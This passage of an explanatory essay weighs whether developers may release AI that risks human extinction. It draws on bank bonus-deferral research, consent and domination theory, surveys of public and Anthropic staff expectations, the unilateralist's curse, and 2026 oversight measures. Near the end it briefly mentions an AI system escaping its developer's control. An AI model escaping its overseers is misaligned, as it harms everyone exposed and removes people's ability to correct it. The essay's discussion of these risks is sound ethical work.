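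When regulators delay bonuses, companies can also respond by changing the size of the bonus or paying higher salaries. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) models this for banks whose shareholders want employees to take too much risk. In the model, a required delay reliably reduces risk only if it is moderate and the employees could earn a lot elsewhere. A very long delay increases risk. Leading AI researchers could probably earn a lot elsewhere, which gives some support to a moderate delay.

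Hoffmann and colleagues would rather make shareholders put up more of their own money, so that they have more to lose. A similar rule could require AI investors to set aside money for victims, though this would mainly make them more careful about disasters short of extinction.

Evidence from actual bank pay rules is limited. Ten years after regulators introduced the rules, Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022) noted that some research linked them to initially lower bank risk. Other research found that a cap on bonuses hurt banks' performance, and top executives' pay shifted from bonuses to salaries.

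Competition between AI companies could make delayed pay even less effective. In a laboratory experiment with 253 people, Harris, Tanaka and Soane found that participants took less risk when they could forfeit a bonus, but the effect was much weaker when their pay depended on beating their peers. Participants also took less risk when they received a bonus only if their team avoided a loss. A similar rule for AI might make bonuses at every leading company depend on the whole industry avoiding a serious accident, though the stakes in the experiment were tiny by comparison.

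### People not yet born

If an AI system caused a disaster ten years after its release, a child born five years after the release could die in it, having had only half as many years of gains as older people. The loss would fall on a real person, so anyone who objects to endangering outsiders has to count it, even though the child did not exist when developers decided to release the system.

Most of the people whom extinction would deprive of a future are people who would never be born. If only people already alive count, those who gain from AI and those at risk can still be largely the same, despite their differences in age. But if possible people count too, they vastly outnumber everyone now alive, so the early gains go to only a small fraction of those at risk. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) defends the view that, in the most important decisions people face today, the best options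 overall are close to the best for the far future. On that view, lowering the risk of extinction could justify waiting a very long time for AI's benefits.

Bostrom's launch dates leave out people who might exist in the future, so they can't settle when to launch for anyone who thinks those people count. Waiting for the sake of those future people would mainly harm people who are now old or ill.

One critic in the online discussion of the paper argued that living people already care about future generations, since governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Bostrom, who thinks governments mainly serve living citizens, replied that governments often leave debts to future generations. The critic accepted that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but said this is very different from not minding if humanity ends. The distinction matters because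 even a modest concern for the future can justify a much longer wait, as the earlier examples showed.

Progress in safety may also lead decision-makers who care only about their own lives to launch dangerous systems they would otherwise hold back. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish actors should accept larger gambles than humanity as a whole should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of extinction. For example, a group of selfish developers that accepts an extinction risk of up to 30% will hold back a system with a 50% risk. If a new safety technique cuts the risk to 25%, the group will launch the system, and humanity will face a 25% risk of extinction that it would not have faced from that system without the technique.

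## Who has a say in taking the risk

The heart patient in Bostrom's comparison decides whether to have the operation after the surgeon explains the chance of dying from it. Almost none of the people an AI release would endanger get that choice. They could object to the release even if it improved the prospects of every one of them, just as a patient can object to a beneficial operation they never agreed to.

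### Consent and benefit

Maria, Ben and Carla have the same heart disease, and the same operation would give each of them ten more years. Maria hears the odds and agrees, which is actual consent. Ben arrives unconscious, and the surgeon operates because Ben would probably agree if he could, which is hypothetical consent. Carla hears the odds and refuses, but the surgeon operates anyway while she is under anesthetic for something minor. All three get their ten years, but that benefit doesn't answer Carla's serious complaint against the surgeon.

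Hypothetical consent is reasonable in Ben's case because nobody can ask him and the surgeon has no sign that he would refuse. A card in his wallet refusing heart surgery would change that. Developers make a similar argument when they defend a release by saying it improves everyone's prospects, because they are claiming that well-informed people would accept the risk. That argument suits infants, who can't answer for themselves, but adults can be asked, and many Americans have said in polls that they would rather wait.

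Getting actual consent from everyone is impossible. If all eight billion people had to agree, a single refusal would stop any release, which is the kind of stalemate Hansson feared. For public dangers, a vote usually replaces individual consent. A resident who votes against a nearby nuclear plant and loses hasn't agreed to live beside it, but had as much say as any neighbor and can campaign to close it later.

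Using AI doesn't amount to consent either. A chatbot subscriber agrees to a price and terms of service. Canceling the subscription doesn't reduce their risk of extinction, whereas Maria could have avoided the risk of surgery by saying no.

A statement released in October 2025 and signed by five Nobel laureates called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. A referendum or a vote in a legislature could show such buy-in, but a minority would still not have consented.

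### Power without control

In 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks and waved guns at self-driving cars that Google was testing there, and slashed the cars' tires. One of the cars had nearly hit a 10-year-old boy. His father, Mr. O'Polka, said he did not want to be the companies' "real-world mistake". O'Polka's wife complained that nobody had asked whether the family was willing to take part in the trial.

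Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that the tests wronged this family even though no car hurt them. The two philosophers call this wrong domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere with you when you have no control over how it is used. They take the idea from republican political philosophy (unrelated to the American party), mainly from Philip Pettit. Republican philosophers often give the example of an enslaved person whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. Nobody is interfering with him, but he is still unfree because the master could change his mind at any time without penalty.

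Maheshwari and Nyholm identify three features of a dominating risk: power differences, dependency and arbitrariness. All three are present in Chandler and seem to be present when a company releases an AI system that might cause extinction.

Power is unequal when one side can endanger the other and the other can't do the same. Google could put experimental cars on the O'Polkas' street, but the family had no comparable power over Google. The head of an AI lab can endanger a farmer who has no way to endanger the lab.

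People are more dependent the harder it is for them to get away. A swimming coach exposes a pupil to some danger but doesn't dominate them, because the pupil can find another coach. The O'Polkas could have escaped the cars only by moving or staying indoors, but nobody can escape a danger to all of humanity by moving away.

Power is arbitrary when the people subject to it don't control how it is used. Maheshwari and Nyholm point out that companies had moved their tests to Arizona from states such as California to avoid stricter safety rules, and that no procedure required anyone to consult residents. How arbitrary power is depends on how many of a person's options someone else can control, and on whether the person has safeguards that are reliable, effective and easy to use. A developer that must answer to a court or an elected regulator therefore has less arbitrary power than one that answers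 only to its founders.

On this account, benefits don't remove the wrong. O'Polka might one day be glad to own a self-driving car, but Maheshwari and Nyholm think this doesn't outweigh his complaint about how the company treated him. Compensation doesn't remove the wrong either, because people can still be dominated after they receive it. The two philosophers would add a condition to Hansson's principle, so that a system of risk-taking must work to the advantage of the people at risk and also avoid domination.

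A company's good intentions don't solve this problem either. Suppose a lab tests its systems for years, releases only those that would benefit everyone, and never causes any harm. If nobody outside could have stopped it from doing otherwise, outsiders still depended on its goodwill, like the man with the kind master. Even people who find this hard to accept as a complaint, since nothing bad happened to them, might reasonably worry that the lab's next managers will be less careful.

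Equals can dominate each other too. Maheshwari and Nyholm imagine two reckless drunk drivers on the same road, each of whom could kill the other. Neither has a higher status, but each is at the mercy of someone they can't control. This example doesn't fit well with the claim that power differences are a core feature of domination. Maheshwari and Nyholm seem to mean that each driver has unchecked power over the other, whether or not one has more of it.

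Reciprocal risk can therefore be objectionable because each person lacks control over most of the danger, a reason that Fletcher's theory leaves out. The five founders in the earlier race endangered each other equally, so Fletcher would give them little ground for demanding compensation. They all profited from creating the danger and were exposed to it, but each founder's survival depended on four other people's decisions.

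### Objections to this account

Maheshwari and Nyholm consider an objection to their other main example, in which contractors sent cleaners into offices that people with COVID-19 had used, without telling the cleaners about the infections. Employers already have a lot of power over cleaners, so perhaps the wrong lies in that relationship and the risk is only a symptom. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that a new risk can strengthen an employer's power or extend it to another part of a worker's life. An employer who already controlled a cleaner's hours now also controls whether she gets sick. The objection is weaker in the case of AI developers, because most outsiders had no relationship with them before the release put them in the developer's power.

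Another objection is that too many ordinary activities would be wrong on this account. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park puts strangers at slight risk without asking them, and every driver does something similar. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that such activities may involve a little domination, which counts against them, but that the benefits often outweigh it. They think the benefits don't outweigh the domination in the cases of the cars and the cleaners.

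This reply is plausible, but developers could use it too. If benefits can outweigh the domination involved in driving, they might also outweigh the domination involved in releasing an AI system that cured most diseases. The account would then show that the release wrongs people in one respect, but not that it is wrong overall. Maheshwari and Nyholm give no method for weighing benefits against domination. People also have more control over driving than over AI. Drivers need licenses, must obey speed limits that elected governments set, and can sue each other, and these controls are much of what makes driving tolerable.

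The account may also miss some wrongful risks. A parent who smokes in a small apartment endangers a child. The researcher He Jiankui exposed twin girls to a risk of cancer by editing their genes when they were embryos, and announced their birth in 2018. Both acts seem wrong, but Pettit's theory concerns how adults should treat other adults, and a baby has no independence to lose. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that other principles, such as a duty of care, must explain these cases. The objection from domination therefore covers only some of the people AI puts at risk. Giving every adult a vote would answer much of the adults' complaint, but it would not by itself protect infants, because voters could ignore their interests.

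### What insiders and outsiders expect

Whether people would agree to a release depends partly on what they expect from it, and people who work on AI expect more from AI than the public does. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) compared 2024 surveys of a representative sample of 5,410 American adults and of 1,013 experts. They drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

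Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for Anthropic in *The AI expectations gap*. They asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions in August 2026, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

| Question | Group compared with the public | That group | US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI have a very or somewhat positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years? | AI experts | 56% | 17% |
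| Will AI benefit you personally, rather than harm you? | AI experts | 76% | 24% |
| Do you want more control over how AI is used in your life? | AI experts | 57% | 55% |
| Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | Anthropic staff | 91% | 39% |
| Will AI be able to do at least 80% of your current work by 2030? | Anthropic staff | Over half | 5% of workers |

The experts only roughly represent insiders, because many work at universities and have no say over releases. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

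The reply to the externality objection depends on the gains spreading widely, so the answers about personal benefit matter most to it. Only 24% of the public expected to benefit, while 43% expected harm and a third were unsure. They may be wrong, but a developer who argues that everyone would accept the risk if asked has to explain why people would accept it for gains that most of them don't expect to receive.

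Anthropic's employees and the public seem to reason alike about AI's effects, but the employees expect AI to do much more of their work. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. On average, employees thought AI could do the work that fills 75% of their working hours by 2030, while American workers said 28%. An economic model using these answers gave a median forecast for American economic growth in 2030 of 17.1% from the employees' answers and 5.4% from the public's.

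Jones, whose growth model appeared earlier, is one of the researchers, and his rule shows how much this gap could matter. An American who values a year of life at six years of consumption should start using AI only if the growth it brings is more than six times the yearly risk of extinction. The employees' median forecast of 17.1% growth would justify a risk of up to about 2.9% a year, while the public's median forecast of 5.4% would justify only 0.9%. These limits treat a forecast for one year as a lasting rate and credit all the growth to AI. At a risk of 2%, an employee with the median forecast would go ahead and a member of the public with the median forecast would not, even if they had the same income, faced the same danger and agreed about its size.

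The surveys can't show which group is right. Employees see new systems earlier than the public does, but they also have careers and shares that depend on AI doing well. People who expect more from AI don't necessarily fear it less, as the warnings from Anthropic's own researchers show.

### What the public says about waiting

The public has remained wary of AI. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults that ended in July, found that 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years and 18% expected a positive one. In the same survey, 68% said the government had done too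 little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much.

Those questions cover everything from chatbots to jobs. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the October 2025 statement, surveyed 2,000 adults about more powerful systems for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). After reading short definitions, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Transformer, whose publisher receives money from the institute, reports that 30% chose never and 34% chose only after proof of safety. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

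People can easily agree that a dangerous product should wait for proof of safety when the question mentions no downside to waiting. A fuller question might say that waiting ten years would cut the risk from 10% to 3% but delay a cure for cancer. In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) asked 51,993 Americans to name their top three from a list of measures that might ensure AI serves humanity. Among respondents, 27% chose slowing development for safety, while 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm. In the same survey, 48% named curing diseases as one of their top three hopes for AI. The two surveys don't contradict each other, since a person could want superhuman AI to wait and still think liability matters more. But together they suggest that support for a delay depends a lot on the question.

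Older people were less pessimistic about AI than younger ones in the Annenberg survey. Among people aged 65 and over, 21% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country and 30% a negative one, compared with 11% and 47% among those under 30. This fits Bostrom's argument that the old have less to lose and more need of new medicine. In an earlier round of the survey, 63% of the oldest group expected AI to help medical research, compared with 43% of the youngest. But the young were also more worried about jobs, so the difference may have little to do with how many years people have left.

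Bostrom warns that people's stated preferences may not match their interests, because they may misjudge the risk or how good life would be afterward. That is a fair reason not to treat a poll as conclusive about whether a release would benefit people, but a weaker reason to let developers decide. Similarly, a surgeon who thinks a patient has misjudged the odds should explain them again and still accept the patient's answer.

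Most Americans do not seem to want developers to have the final say. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. By comparison, 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. These answers suggest that outsiders may care less about voting on each system than about having someone other than the developer in charge.

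### The most optimistic developer decides

Different risk estimates would cause trouble even if everyone wanted the same outcome, because each developer can act alone. If a step by any one of them would affect everybody, the most optimistic developer will take it first. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The earlier example of five developers with different risk estimates is a case of it.

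The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will wrongly judge a dangerous system safe. If each developer has a 10% chance of making this mistake and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten developers makes it is about 65%.

Requiring everyone's agreement creates the opposite problem, because one developer can block a safe system by wrongly judging it dangerous. Suppose each developer also has a 10% chance of making this mistake. The table compares four rules.

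| Rule for releasing a system | Chance of releasing a dangerous one | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| One developer decides | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five can release it | 41% | 0.001% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Barnett used this symmetry to answer the worry about the curse. He argued that letting anyone go ahead does harm mainly when a project is bad, and that it helps good projects proceed. Giving regulators or rivals a veto would create the opposite curse by blocking some good projects.

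He is right about the symmetry, but nobody knows in advance which projects are good. Which rule is better depends on how common dangerous systems are and how much worse it is to release one than to block a safe system. If extinction is nine times as bad as losing a safe system, and safe and dangerous systems are equally common, a veto does far less expected damage than letting anyone release. If dangerous systems are very rare, the veto could do more harm. In the table, a majority vote avoids most errors of both kinds. It would help less in practice, because AI companies use similar tests and read the same research, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

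A vote among developers would also leave outsiders without any say. In surgery, the surgeon usually estimates the risk and the patient decides whether it is worth taking. Similarly, technical experts could estimate the probability of an AI disaster, and a public body could set the highest probability it will accept. The two jobs are hard to separate completely, because experts who want a system released could lower their estimates to meet the limit.

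### Outsiders' means of control in late 2026

American states have started to place legal duties on the largest AI developers. California's disclosure law, SB 53, is already in force. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, The Paypers reported in November. In July, the governor of Illinois signed what the law firm Morrison Foerster described as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which will begin in 2028.

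These duties make it easier for outsiders to learn what a developer is doing, but they don't require the developer to get anyone's permission before a release. The largest New York fine for a first violation is less than a millionth of Anthropic's value when it listed on the stock market, so developers can still act with near impunity. Anthropic has proposed a policy framework, mentioned in its survey report, that goes further. Independent experts would have to test the most advanced models, and the government could block or recall dangerous ones.

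Voluntary agreements fill some of the gap. On December 3, 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, under an accord they had signed with President Trump in September. In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or shared risk limits, according to The Next Web. A company that breaks a voluntary promise may damage its reputation, but because it can still choose to break it, its power remains largely at its own discretion, in Pettit's terms.

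Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November and can remove confidential information from their reports or ask them to delay publication. Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners that governments place in large banks. But bank examiners report to an authority that can order a bank to change course, while the most METR can do is tell the public what it found.

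Buying shares gives outsiders very little control of Anthropic. In October, Fortune described the company's structure based on its filing to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own company stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share owned by their joint company. They would keep that control even after giving away the shares they have pledged. They would lose it only if fewer than three of them remained in the joint company for 90 days.

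The trust does give some power to trustees who, like the health officials who approve a vaccine, can judge a release without gaining from a higher share price. This makes them less likely to accept too much risk for money. But the public doesn't choose the trustees, and the company can amend the trust's powers. Outsiders therefore depend on the trustees and founders being conscientious, and republicans object to that kind of dependence even when the people in power are conscientious.

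Americans can also elect politicians who promise stricter laws. About 96% of the world's people live in other countries and can't vote in those elections, although an American company's mistake could kill them too. Their own governments can restrict what a company sells there, but that wouldn't protect them from a system that escaped its developer's control in California.

### Stopping AI also decides for others

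Most of these proposals would give outsiders more power to refuse the risk. Bostrom argues that refusing is also risky, because without superintelligence people will go on dying of illness and old age, and humanity will still face other dangers, such as engineered diseases.

Suppose Dana has a disease that will kill her within three years. Superintelligence might cure it, but a government bans further development of it without asking Dana whether she wanted a part in the decision. She could say that healthy people used their power to take away her best chance of survival, and she would be as much at their mercy as the O'Polkas were at Google's.

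One answer is that releasing a dangerous system exposes people to a new risk, while holding it back leaves their existing risks unchanged. Maheshwari and Nyholm define imposing a risk as creating or increasing the chance that something bad happens to someone else. A company that decides not to build a system doesn't make Dana's disease any more dangerous, but a government that forbids a willing company to build it raises her chance of dying above what it would otherwise have been. Bostrom's point is therefore stronger against a ban than against a developer's own decision to hold back.

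Even a ban might be justified as protection for everyone else. A police officer can stop a driver who is rushing Dana to the hospital at 100 miles an hour through crowded streets, even though Dana may die as a result, because the driver had no right to endanger the pedestrians. The comparison is less clear if most of the pedestrians will eventually need the same hospital and some would rather accept the risk from the car, which is how defenders of a release see the world's population.

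In ordinary medicine, one patient can accept a risky operation and another can refuse it. People can't choose individually whether to take the risk of superintelligence. Launching it overrides people who would rather wait, and banning it overrides people who can't wait, so lack of consent alone doesn't determine which choice is right. It can still count against letting a few people decide without being accountable to everyone else.

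One advantage of waiting, as a way of giving people a say, is that the survivors can still change their minds, which nobody can do after an extinction. But at the present rate, about 62 million people die each year, and they lose the chance to reconsider too. Launching a year earlier would save only those whom AI's cures reached in time.

Bostrom also warns that enforcing a pause could require powerful surveillance and control, and could push the future in a totalitarian direction. A pause might then replace the power of AI companies with that of a less accountable authority. Whoever can stop AI therefore needs checks too, such as having to publish reasons and face challenges in court. A ban could also expire every two years unless elected representatives voted to renew it, so that people like Dana could regularly argue against it.
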